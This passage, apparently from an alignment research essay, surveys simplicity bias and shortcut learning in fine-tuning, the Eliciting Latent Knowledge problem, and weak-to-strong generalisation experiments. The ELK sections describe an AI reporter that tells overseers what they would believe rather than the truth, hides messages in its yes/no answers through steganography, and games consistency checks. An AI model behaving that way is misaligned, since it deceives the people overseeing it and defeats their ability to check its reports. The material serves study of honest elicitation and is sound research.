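Labelling errors can also reverse the ranking. Urdshals and colleagues use a two-part code, which counts the bits needed to state a rule plus the bits needed to state the data to someone who knows the rule. A label that is very likely under the rule needs almost no bits, while one with probability 1/32 needs 5.

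Suppose the reviewer makes systematic mistakes, such as approving any program with tidy comments, and the rival rule predicts them. Each mistake then adds about 5 bits more to the intended rule's total than to the rival's. Four mistakes cancel the 20-bit gap, and with five the totals are 35 bits for the intended rule and 30 for the rival. Random mistakes that neither rule predicts add the same number of bits to both totals, so they don't affect the comparison.

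The 20-bit advantage is fixed, while the penalty for errors grows with the amount of data. If 1% of labels are systematically wrong, 500 examples are enough to produce the five errors. With 100,000 examples there would be 1,000 errors, and the intended rule's penalty would be 5,000 bits.

### Which features fine-tuned models use

Lovering and colleagues (2021) tested a measure close to conditional description length. They measured how extractable a feature was after pretraining by how few bits were needed to transmit the feature's labels and a classifier to someone who already had the inputs. After supervised fine-tuning, models were more likely to rely on more extractable features, even when those features predicted the task's labels less well.

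Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs, in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They had GPT-2, a small language model, continue film reviews. The model earned reward for positive text when the prompt had an intended feature, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and for negative text otherwise. During training, the intended feature usually appeared with a spurious one, such as the word "review" after the rating. Cruz and colleagues varied the proportion of counterexamples, which were prompts with the spurious feature but not the intended one.

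With no counterexamples, the model was more likely to pick up the intended feature when that feature was easier to extract than the spurious one. The easiest intended features needed no counterexamples. For three harder ones, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts before the spurious feature stopped misleading the model.

The model sometimes ignored the spurious feature without learning the intended one. In most tasks with a hard intended feature, it still did poorly on prompts that had only that feature. In the hardest task, a high proportion of counterexamples led it to write negative text regardless of the prompt.

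Cruz and colleagues studied one pair of features at a time and discarded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature. Their results still support part of the argument for simplicity, because fine-tuning seems to favor what is simple given the model's existing representations. But it does so without an added penalty on complexity, and it favors easy shortcuts for the same reason.

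The built-in bias also affects what networks learn from scratch. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) altered this bias by changing the activation function, which each unit applies to its total input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. They searched for activation functions that improved generalisation on particular datasets, then measured how much each network's output rose and fell along straight lines between training examples.

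ReLU was already close to the best choice for classifying images. It did worse when the network had to predict the digit in an image as a number on a scale, and the networks that did better on this task computed more complex functions. On 16 datasets of tabular records, ordinary ReLU networks were generally less accurate than decision trees, and the new activation functions closed the gap. On 22 arithmetic and algebra tasks, a single activation function tuned for all of them raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%. Teney and colleagues accept that a bias towards simplicity works very well on average, but it hurts performance on practical tasks like the last three.

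Teney and colleagues also trained networks on collages that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Tuning the activation function for the photographs made the network rely on them more, but it was still less accurate than a network trained on collages where only the photograph predicted the label. The tuning used validation images in which only the photograph was informative, so they had to know which half they wanted the network to use.

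*What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (Wu, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) found a similar preference when one network, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The pictures combined a photograph, an item of clothing and a box of random pixels whose position could reveal the label. When the position revealed the label for both networks, the student learned to use the box and ignored the photograph and the clothing. Wu and colleagues then separately tried two auxiliary losses, one that matched the networks' responses to small changes in the picture and one that matched their internal representations. Both reduced the bias in some cases, but the student favoured the box even with matched representations.

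### What common training methods penalise

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss equal to the sum of the squared parameters. This penalty approximates description length in a code that uses fewer bits for parameters near zero, but it can differ between two sets of parameters that compute the same function. Multiplying a value by 2 and then by 3 has the same effect as multiplying it by 1 and then by 6, yet the squares add up to 13 in the first case and 37 in the second. Even the smallest penalty for implementing a rule grows as the network applies the rule more strongly, so a strong simple rule can have a larger penalty than a weak complicated one.

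The evidence that weight decay simplifies functions is thin. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) found that the density of these regions dropped late in training, and that stronger weight decay correlated with an earlier drop. In fine-tuning, weight decay also penalises the model's existing concepts, because it pulls parameters towards zero. Penalising the distance from the pretrained parameters would be closer to conditional description length.

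Early stopping ends training before the loss reaches its minimum. Urdshals and colleagues' later checkpoints had higher learning coefficients, so stopping early should keep the coefficient lower. In the collage experiment, networks trained long enough came to rely mainly on the simple features, so stopping earlier could leave them less dependent on the digit, though early stopping doesn't necessarily prevent shortcuts. A network can become more complex overall while depending more on its simplest feature.

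Low-rank fine-tuning keeps the pretrained parameters fixed and learns a restricted change to add to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, a rank-8 change takes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Counting only what fine-tuning adds makes this the closest of these methods to conditional description length, but it is still a loose approximation. At 16 bits per number, the change to that one table takes about a million bits, and in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' comparison, the longest of the best programs were always ones that stored extra parameters. Much smaller changes are sometimes enough. Urdshals and colleagues cite a result in which adjusting 200 parameters gave 90% of the performance of fine-tuning all 335 million parameters of a model.

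A limit on the size of the change also doesn't rank the behaviours that fit within it. If the limit is a million bits, a 10-bit behaviour and a 30-bit one both fit easily, and the task loss determines which one the network learns.

### When a stronger bias helps

A stronger simplicity bias can overcome systematic errors if the intended behaviour really is shorter to describe. In the example of 100,000 labels with 1,000 systematic errors, developers can strengthen the bias by multiplying each rule's length by a weight. The intended rule's 20-bit advantage in length outweighs its 5,000-bit disadvantage in fitting the labels once the weight is above 250. A rule that always gives the same answer and gets 30,000 labels wrong would be favoured only above 14,500, so developers would have a wide range of weights to choose from.

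If the intended rule needs 20 features and the rival needs three, no weight on the penalty will make training favour the intended rule. If each rule needs one feature, the penalty makes no difference, and the choice depends on which rule makes fewer errors. Simplifying a model after training carries a similar risk. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that rounding parameters so that a model fits on a phone tends to trade accuracy for lower complexity, which could favour a shortcut.

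When a shortcut is easier to extract than the intended feature, counterexamples are a more direct remedy than a penalty. A developer who suspects that a code-reviewing model relies on tidy comments can plant bugs in programs with tidy comments and label them as buggy. But the developer has to think of the shortcut first, and counterexamples are hardest to make for programs too intricate for developers to judge. Without counterexamples, the model's behaviour on those programs will depend largely on which feature was easier to extract after pretraining.

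## Penalising complexity and computation to get honest answers

Developers who can't make counterexamples could still look for a penalty that favours the intended behaviour. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) tried several such penalties on paper and found a way for each to fail. Their problem, usually shortened to ELK, is how to get a model to report things it has worked out but people can't check.

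### The SmartVault

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. An AI operates the machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. The AI then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people, or to a model trained on people's judgements.

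Many sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake looks as good as one that keeps the real diamond safe. Extra cameras would make deception harder, but the AI would still search for actions that look good on all of them.

To predict what a hacked camera will show, the predictor presumably has to represent the hacking. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider attaching a second module, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal values and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard cases.

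At least two reporters perform perfectly on the easy cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator can find the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

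| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it after secretly hacking the camera | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only on the secret theft, which the people who label the training data would get wrong too.

Better labels only partly solve the problem. Someone who operates the vault and tries to fool onlookers can correctly label thefts that the onlookers would miss, and AI assistants could teach people to recognise more. But the reporter could then simulate a better-informed person, and it would still be wrong about any trick that person doesn't understand.

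So Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would be harder for the human simulator to keep low. They assumed the labels contain no mistakes, so the two reporters have the same task loss and only the penalty determines which one training favours.

### Complexity

The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. A penalty on complexity should therefore favour the translator, especially if developers train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is.

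The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends on the human model, so it stays the same however large the predictor becomes, while the translator's complexity can keep growing. A predictor might represent the room as rigid objects, molecules, atoms or physical fields, and each of these representations is further from the human concept "diamond" than the one before.

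Suppose the simulator has a complexity of 1,000 units, and each layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and ours adds 100 units to the translator's complexity. With four layers, the translator's complexity is 400, so the penalty selects the translator. With ten, the two are equally complex. With eleven, the translator's complexity is 1,100, and the penalty selects the simulator at any positive λ.

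Christiano and colleagues concede that the physical world doesn't have endless layers. They are more worried about a messy mismatch, in which the predictor's concepts are neither more detailed nor more general than ours and may not even look like concepts. Such a mismatch would make the translator longer without adding countable layers.

The simulator's penalty may also be much less than 1,000. A predictor that has learned to predict people already contains a model of them, so a reporter that can reuse that model needs to add very little. If reuse reduces the simulator's penalty to 200, the simulator has the lower penalty beyond two layers.

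One proposal tries to offset the translator's extra bits by shortening that same model of people. People answer easy questions mostly correctly, so a definition of correct answers is also a partial description of people. In one example, the predictor takes N bits, honest answering takes another 10,000 and imitating people takes 1,000. If the definition of honest answers saved 10,000 bits in describing people, a model with both ways of answering would take N + 1,000 bits. A model that only imitates would take the same number, so something else would still have to favour honesty.

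### Natural abstractions as a limit on the layers

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, a good predictor will already have something close to our concept of a diamond. There would be perhaps two or three layers to translate rather than eleven, so the counterexample would rarely arise.

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, made this connection in a post in *Alignment Stream of Thought*, a series he warned was rough and unfinished. He suggested that even if no method solves ELK in every case, translators might be short enough in practice because models' concepts are not so different from ours. This is most likely to hold for language models, since human concepts are built into the text they learn from.

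Gao had become much less optimistic about this by the time he wrote the post. With unlimited computing power, the best way to predict a room is to simulate every molecule in it, so human abstractions must eventually stop being the best ones. The number of layers could fall as models improve and then rise again. The hope is that models powerful enough to be dangerous are in the range where the number is low, which Gao called "plausible but kind of iffy". He also warned against reading too much into experiments in which larger models have more natural abstractions, because the trend could reverse.

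That warning applies to Huh and colleagues' finding that more capable models have more similar representations. But real predictors have limited capacity, which is why Wentworth expected them to use concepts such as "tree". We can't tell from Gao's argument how capable a model must be before human concepts become a bad use of its capacity.

A later post in the series, *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, online by March 2023, raises a different difficulty. Suppose a model has to predict someone who judges by sight whether objects are trees. A good enough fake will fool this person, so the concept "what this person will call a tree" is more useful to the model than "tree". Developers who found a tree-like concept in the model might have found the human simulator's version. Much of Gao's remaining optimism came from the possibility that the concept of a real tree would also be useful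 for the model's own predictions.

The same post relays Collin Burns's argument that the translator has a short description. A fairly short list of correct answers to questions nobody can yet answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, might be enough to distinguish the reporter that gives the truth from those that give human opinion. We don't have the list, but its existence would limit how many bits are needed to specify the translator. Gao found this plausible but doubted that it would help, because turning a description of a few hundred bits into a working reporter can take an enormous amount of computation, and that reporter may be a very large network. A penalty on parameters would depend on the size of that network rather than the length of the description.

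### Computation time

The human simulator has to run its model of a person to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. Penalising computation should therefore favour the translator.

The large predictor is a problem here too, because if it has 10¹³ variables, the translator might have to check a great many of them to answer almost any question. However, the translator now has an advantage that may grow with the predictor. Drawing correct conclusions from evidence can be arbitrarily hard, so no simulator does it perfectly, and a simulator that gets more answers right needs more computation. The predictor has already done much of that computation, and the translator can use the results without repeating it.

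This matters only if the training questions are hard enough. If a modest, fixed amount of reasoning answers all of them correctly, extra reasoning doesn't help the simulator, and with a large enough predictor the simulator is faster than the translator. Some very hard questions don't help either. If the footage includes an encrypted message, neither the simulator nor the predictor can read it, so the translator has no advantage. Developers would need questions that the predictor can answer but a fast simulator can't, and people would still have to know the answers. Using the predictor's results would also have to be the easiest way to speed up the reporter, because otherwise training would find some other shortcut for the simulator.

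Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computation than about penalising complexity, and couldn't rule out that a clever choice of questions would make the computation penalty work.

Developers could also penalise program length and running time together by using a circuit prior, which favours reporters that need fewer logic gates. A circuit has no loops, so a short program that repeats one step a million times may need millions of gates. A reporter with a short program but a long running time therefore no longer counts as simple. A circuit prior doesn't change what happens when the predictor is very large and the questions are easy.

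### Dependence on later results

The predictor works out what happens in the vault before it works out what the camera will show. A reporter that reads only the early results can't rely on the predicted video, so Christiano and colleagues considered penalising a reporter for all the computation behind the values it reads. They would also penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself.

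Suppose the predictor works through a night hour by hour. At 2 a.m. a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera and takes the real one. At 5 a.m. the screen rips. The translator can answer once the predictor has reached 2 a.m., but the simulator can't answer until the predictor reaches 5 a.m., because its answer depends on whether people will notice the theft.

Suppose the thief hacks the camera perfectly at 1 a.m. and will take the diamond at 4 a.m. only if nobody can detect the theft. By 1 a.m. it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but still uncertain whether it will be. A reporter could stop as soon as it finds a good argument either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. Here it would stop at 1 a.m., three hours before an honest reporter, and wrongly report that the diamond is safe. If this shortcut ever saves time on the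 training cases, where both arguments lead to the same answer, the penalty will favour it.

This counterexample works even if the translator is short. The predictor could have exactly our concepts of diamonds, thieves and cameras and still compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. The natural abstraction hypothesis therefore does not rule out the counterexample.

### Working with many predictors

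A translator depends on how a particular predictor represents the world. It might decide whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, so its answers would be meaningless for a predictor in which those variables meant something else. The simulator needs only the video, so it would work with nearly any predictor that represents video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggested penalising a reporter according to the number of predictors it works with.

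A simulator can get around this penalty by containing a copy of the intended predictor and giving nonsense answers if the predictor it is attached to differs from the copy. It then works with only one predictor, like the translator. The copy adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe. For example, a simulation of low-level physics can have an enormous number of variables that all follow the same few laws.

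An even simpler trick works against a version of the penalty that depends only on the size of the smallest predictor the reporter works with. The simulator can check the predictor's size and give nonsense answers if it is below a threshold, which requires storing only one number.

A later proposal, the circuit distillation prior, repairs this penalty. It adds the size of the reporter to the amount of the predictor left unspecified once we know the reporter works with it. Checking the predictor's size achieves almost nothing under this rule, because a huge number of predictors have the same size.

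For example, suppose that the predictor has 5,000 gates, of which 1,500 model people. The translator has 4,000 gates and the simulator has 1,000, because it borrows the predictor's model of people:

| Reporter | Gates in the reporter | Gates of the predictor left unspecified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 3,500 | 4,500 |

The translator works only with the whole predictor, so it leaves none of the predictor unspecified. The simulator doesn't specify the 3,500 gates that model everything except people. It could check those gates against a stored copy, but each gate it checks adds one gate to the simulator and removes one from the unspecified part, so the total doesn't fall.

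A simple count of the reporter's gates would have favoured the simulator by 3,000. The repaired penalty favours the translator by 500, but it shifts the comparison by only 3,500 gates, so the simulator would still win if the translator needed 10,000. A simulator might also find a test that identifies the predictor without checking every gate, although such a test would have to meet very demanding conditions. The proposal doesn't include a practical way to calculate the unspecified part, but it suggests starting by distilling the predictor into a second network.

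### Inconsistent answers

A human simulator's answers can each look reasonable on their own but not when taken together. Suppose two nights are almost identical, except that on one the thief leaves a visible scratch on the camera. A simulator reports tampering only on that night. People who compare the two nights could notice that something is wrong, even without knowing what happened on either.

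Christiano and colleagues hoped that such comparisons would also increase the computation that deception requires. A simulator that can't predict which other nights people will compare has to keep its answers consistent with a vast number of possibilities, and answering honestly might be the way to do that with the least computation.

But a reporter could give answers that pass every check people can apply, whether or not they are true. Christiano and colleagues suspected that a false story that passes always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. The story only has to satisfy a human model of the world, so inventing it may not take more work as the predictor grows. For a large enough predictor, inventing a consistent story could then take less computation than translating. They considered this argument far from conclusive and thought that some consistency check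 might still give the translator a large advantage.

### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center invited others to propose solutions in January and February 2022. *ELK prize results* reports that the centre received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. A proposal could win a prize by surviving all the counterexamples the centre had listed so far. The centre then found new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

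Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal that the reporter should be continuous, meaning that its answers should change little when the world changes little. In a series of thefts, for example, the thief might put a screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen would go up in about 2 milliseconds, between two frames of video. The translator would report every theft. The simulator would report the first nine, then suddenly report that the diamond is safe. Developers could penalise such jumps by looking for pairs of cases in which the predictor's internal values are nearly the same but the reporter's answers are very different.

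This fails if small changes in the predictor's values can represent large changes in the world. For instance, a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, where adding "not" changes very little of the stored text but reverses its meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change abruptly, and a simulator could be smoother. Requiring the predictor to use a smoother representation may not help, because the world itself can change abruptly. For example, a slight change in a ball's speed can determine which side of a ridge it rolls down.

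A more popular idea was to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI. For example, a second model could try to guess the predictor's internal values from the reporter's answers. The translator's answers contain information about those values, while the simulator's contain only what is already in the video.

The weakness is steganography, hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. The reporter could use its choice of words as a code. Developers can prevent that by allowing only "yes" and "no", but the reporter can still encode a message in its answers to the many questions whose answers people don't know. Suppose there are 20 such questions, unrelated to one another, and the more likely answer to each is right 90% of the time. Honest answers carry about 0.47 bits each, or 9.4 bits in total. Answers chosen as a code carry 20 bits, so the dishonest reporter is more useful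 to the second model.

Requiring the answers to be consistent with each other makes such a code harder to use, but the reporter can still choose among consistent stories. There are always several when tampering is possible, and the reporter can say the camera was hacked or not, depending on which answer suits its code.

Another prize-winning idea, from Derek Shiller and others, is to train a series of predictors, each slightly more advanced than the last, and penalise only the change from one reporter to the next. In the earlier example, each extra layer in the predictor adds 100 units to the translator, while switching to the simulator would be a change of 1,000 units. Training would therefore still favour the translator past ten layers. This is similar to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest because each update is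 small.

The method works only if the predictor's concepts change gradually. At some point, training might introduce a second way of predicting that shares nothing with the first and has little influence initially but more later. If a translator for this second way carries a penalty of 1,100 from the start, simulating a person carries a smaller one, and training produces a reporter that is honest about only some of what the predictor has learned.

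### What a counterexample proves

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which it fails. The situation only has to be possible. If a penalty would produce an honest reporter for 99 out of 100 realistic predictors, the breaker wins by describing the hundredth.

They chose this standard because they feared that methods which work on today's systems could fail soon after AI systems become better than people at important tasks, with little warning and no time to invent replacements. Testing an idea on paper is also much faster than training a model. These are good reasons to use the standard when looking for a complete solution, but it makes the results easy to misread. A developer who wants to know whether a complexity penalty would make a particular model more honest needs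 to know how often the counterexample occurs, which the game doesn't measure.

Several of the counterexamples also assume that translation is more complex or takes more computation than the alternative. These include memorising the predictor, inventing a consistent story, and switching to simulation when the predictor uses a new way of predicting. If natural abstractions keep the translator short, all of these failures become less likely. The counterexamples of the camera hacked at 1 a.m. and the predictor that stores sentences don't depend on that assumption, so penalties on late information or on jumps would remain unreliable even if our concepts and the model's were the same.

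In 2021 Christiano gave about a 50% chance that ELK has a solution that works in every case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### Tests on models that hide what they know

Experiments can at least show how often a method recovers knowledge that a model leaves out of its answers. One way is to train a model to answer wrongly in some contexts, as Mallen and others did with their "quirky" models. Because the same model answers correctly in other contexts, researchers have reason to think it has the relevant knowledge even when it answers wrongly.

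In *MechELK*, Ji-Jun Park and colleagues (2026) tested a method for examining a model's internal workings, partly on models of this kind. When the model's own answer was wrong or evasive, the method found the latent knowledge 78.3% of the time. This is encouraging for a diagnostic tool, but a reporter that missed more than a fifth of secret thefts would protect a diamond vault poorly, particularly if an AI were searching for thefts the reporter would miss.

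Researchers can sometimes uncover a model's secrets without looking inside it. A study listed by MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, compared ways of getting models to reveal secrets. The best approach in every setting was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue. Tools that read the model's internal values also helped an AI auditor find the secrets, but they helped less.

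A model can finish a sentence with its secret only if it can already put the secret into words, so there is very little to translate. More generally, researchers can score these experiments only when they know the right answer, so the tests favour knowledge close to human concepts. The tests also measure whether a method can find what a model knows, but a penalty could still select the simulator when that knowledge is easy to find.

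### From penalties to explanations

The centre's current plan depends on explaining why a network does well in training, and doesn't require the honest reporter to be simpler or faster. In the SmartVault example, the translator's answers match the labels because they depend on where the diamond is, while the simulator's match because they depend on what people will see. If developers had an explanation that distinguished these causes, they could penalise the simulator directly, however simple it was. The 2021 report already mentioned a version of this idea.

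*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), a personal account by Michael Winer of the centre, describes how this might work in practice. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as the network acquires it, and use that structure to estimate quantities such as the probability of a catastrophic failure. They would then train the network to reduce the estimate. Unlike with ordinary testing, they would not have to wait for a failure to occur, because the estimate would come from the network's structure.

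Christiano returned to the centre as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that the plan relies on two bets. The first is that every behaviour of a network has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation does not take much more work than training the network to have the behaviour, and he puts the chance of that below 50%. He gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that the centre will know within six to twelve months.

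## Rewarding confidence when the supervisor is weaker than the model

In 2023 Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied imperfect supervision by experiment. They had no model more capable than its human supervisors, so they used a small model to supervise a large one.

They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for a task, then used it to label new examples. Next they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on these labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned a second copy of the large model on correct labels to estimate how well it could do the task. This copy's score is the ceiling.

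They summarised each experiment by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as it would with correct labels has a PGR of 1. For example, in one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, so its PGR was 4.1/7.1, or about 58%. A more capable student reached 64.2% and 74.9% respectively, a PGR of about 42%. With AlexNet's labels, the second student was more accurate than the first, but its PGR was lower because it fell further short of its accuracy with correct labels.

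Most of the experiments used language models related to GPT-4, and the largest had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest. The results of ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels varied a lot by task:

| Task | Gap recovered | With larger students |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
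| First move of a chess puzzle | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Falls |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays poor |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, which is surprising because training rewards students only for agreeing with them. But the results were worst for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how developers train assistants. According to the November 2025 post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, one of the researchers told its author that they had stopped working on the method because it sometimes fails.

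### One step of the confidence loss

With the confidence term that Burns and colleagues added, the total loss is equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy with a different target for each example:

$$\text{target}=(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x)+\alpha\,\hat f_t(x)$$

Here f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, and α is the weight on the student's own answer, f̂_t(x). The student's answer is hardened to 1 if its probability of yes is above a threshold t, and to 0 otherwise.

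Suppose the question is whether a program does what the user asked. The supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the student's hardened answer is 1. Training moves the student's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to the difference between the target and p. With a step size of 1, one step has these effects:

| α | Target | Student's probability after one step |
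|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.708 |
| 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.775 |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.804 |

Without the confidence term, the student moves quickly towards the supervisor's answer. At α = 0.5 it moves more slowly, and at α = 0.75 it becomes slightly more confident that the supervisor is wrong.

If training continued on this example alone with α = 0.5, the student would settle at 0.65 and keep answering yes. If it had started at 0.4, its hardened answer would have been 0 and the target 0.15, so it would have settled on no. The supervisor's label is the same in both cases, so the student's initial answer determines which answer it settles on. Agreeing with the supervisor still gives a lower loss (0.42, compared with 0.65), so the confidence term only allows a student that already favours another answer to keep it.

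In real training, each step changes the answers to many examples at once. Burns and colleagues also increased α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The weak labels therefore dominate at first, which presumably gives the student time to identify the task. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as yes, because half the correct answers in their datasets were yes. Setting the threshold this way made a significant difference in only a few cases, but it gives the student information about the right answers that is unrelated to simplicity.

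On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. For small students it was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and on some datasets it didn't help at any size. Other methods worked better on other tasks, such as chess, where it helped to train a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before.

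The improvement seems to come from the student copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once. Stopping at peak accuracy isn't a usable method because finding the peak requires correct labels, but it shows how much the later training hurts. On language tasks with wide gaps between supervisor and student, stopping at the peak raised PGR by about 15 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning and only about 5 with the confidence loss.

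*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) lists later variants of the loss. One adjusts the balance between the supervisor's labels and the student's answers during training, and another combines several weak supervisors in a Bayesian estimate.

### Salience as a prior over tasks

Burns and colleagues think a student model can outperform its supervisor when the intended task is salient, meaning the pretrained student already represents the relevant concept in a way that makes the task easy to learn.

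They tested this with linear classifiers, which can use only concepts that the network represents as directions. On a selection of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained on correct labels was 72% accurate when attached to the pretrained student. Fine-tuning the whole student on correct labels gave 82%. When they fine-tuned the student on weak labels first and then trained the classifier on correct ones, it reached 78%, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the network.

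They could also increase salience without labels. Before the preference task, they trained students to predict the text of the conversations, without showing them which answers people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when they gave the ceiling model the same extra training.

These results support the explanation, but Burns and colleagues list defining salience well as an open problem. Without a good definition, researchers can easily call a task salient just because the student learned it, which would be as circular as Carlsmith's "trivial simplicity". Extractability could serve as an independent measure because it can be calculated before fine-tuning.

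EleutherAI compares salience to a Bayesian prior over tasks. The weak labels fit the supervisor's heuristics better than they fit the truth, so they are stronger evidence for the heuristics. The student can still learn the truth if its prior for the truth is high enough. On this reading, the bias towards salient tasks works like a regulariser.

Confidence is at best an indirect form of simplicity bias, because a student that confidently predicts the supervisor's mistakes scores as well on the confidence term as one that confidently predicts the truth. The loss reduces the weight of the supervisor's labels to 1 − α, so the outcome depends more on what is already easy for the student. That helps if the intended task is the salient one, but if imitating the supervisor is easier, the loss can make the student more confident in the imitation.

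EleutherAI describes the same risk for a related method, in which a trained student relabels the training data and a fresh copy learns from the new labels. After many rounds, the student might converge on whatever function is most salient to it, even one unrelated to the original task.

Methods closer to penalising complexity did less well. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, low-rank fine-tuning and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but none produced a significant improvement. They caution that their students were bad at imitating supervisors anyway, so these methods might matter more for a student that can easily learn its supervisor's mistakes. Even so, the success of the confidence loss is not evidence that a complexity penalty would work.

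### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. It used 25 datasets, including the original 22 language datasets. On four of these, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly, so there was no gap to recover. On each of the other 21, the student beat its supervisor.

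The evidence for the confidence loss was much weaker. It did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the two losses were equally good, it would win on at least 16 by chance about 1.3% of the time. But tests that also account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 for the average effect and 0.079 for the typical effect, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. The differences on the five datasets where it did worse must have been fairly large compared with those where it did better.

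This is consistent with the original results, since Burns and colleagues also found little benefit at about this size. The large improvement for GPT-4 still lacks an independent check.

EleutherAI also tested several other ways to make the student rely more on what it finds salient:

- Two rounds of relabelling by the student did not consistently improve PGR.
- An auxiliary loss that penalised uncertainty without hardening the student's answers was not convincingly better than cross-entropy. Nor was training only on examples where the student was unsure.
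- Simple classifiers attached to the student's middle layer did badly on many datasets. Using their answers to replace the weak labels, or to remove the most suspicious 10%, also did worse than ordinary training.

The classifiers are the closest of these to a test of a simplicity penalty. One was a logistic regression with a penalty on the size of its weights. EleutherAI could increase this penalty to favour whatever was most prominent in the student's representation, but no setting was clearly better than the one in the main experiment. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already elicit nearly all of the student's knowledge about these tasks. If so, a stronger bias would add little.

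### What limits the student's gains

Training pushes the student to agree with its supervisor, but the student can improve on the supervisor only by disagreeing. If they disagree on 5% of yes-or-no questions, their accuracies can differ by at most 5 percentage points, so a student with a 70% accurate supervisor would be at most 75% accurate, however capable it is.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a similar result for predicted probabilities:

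$$|L_{\text{student}}-L_{\text{supervisor}}|\le C\sqrt{D}$$

L is the error relative to the truth, D is the disagreement between student and supervisor, and C is a constant. Ordinary training minimises D, so fitting the labels for longer reduces the largest gain the student could make. A student that imitates its supervisor closely also copies the supervisor's calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

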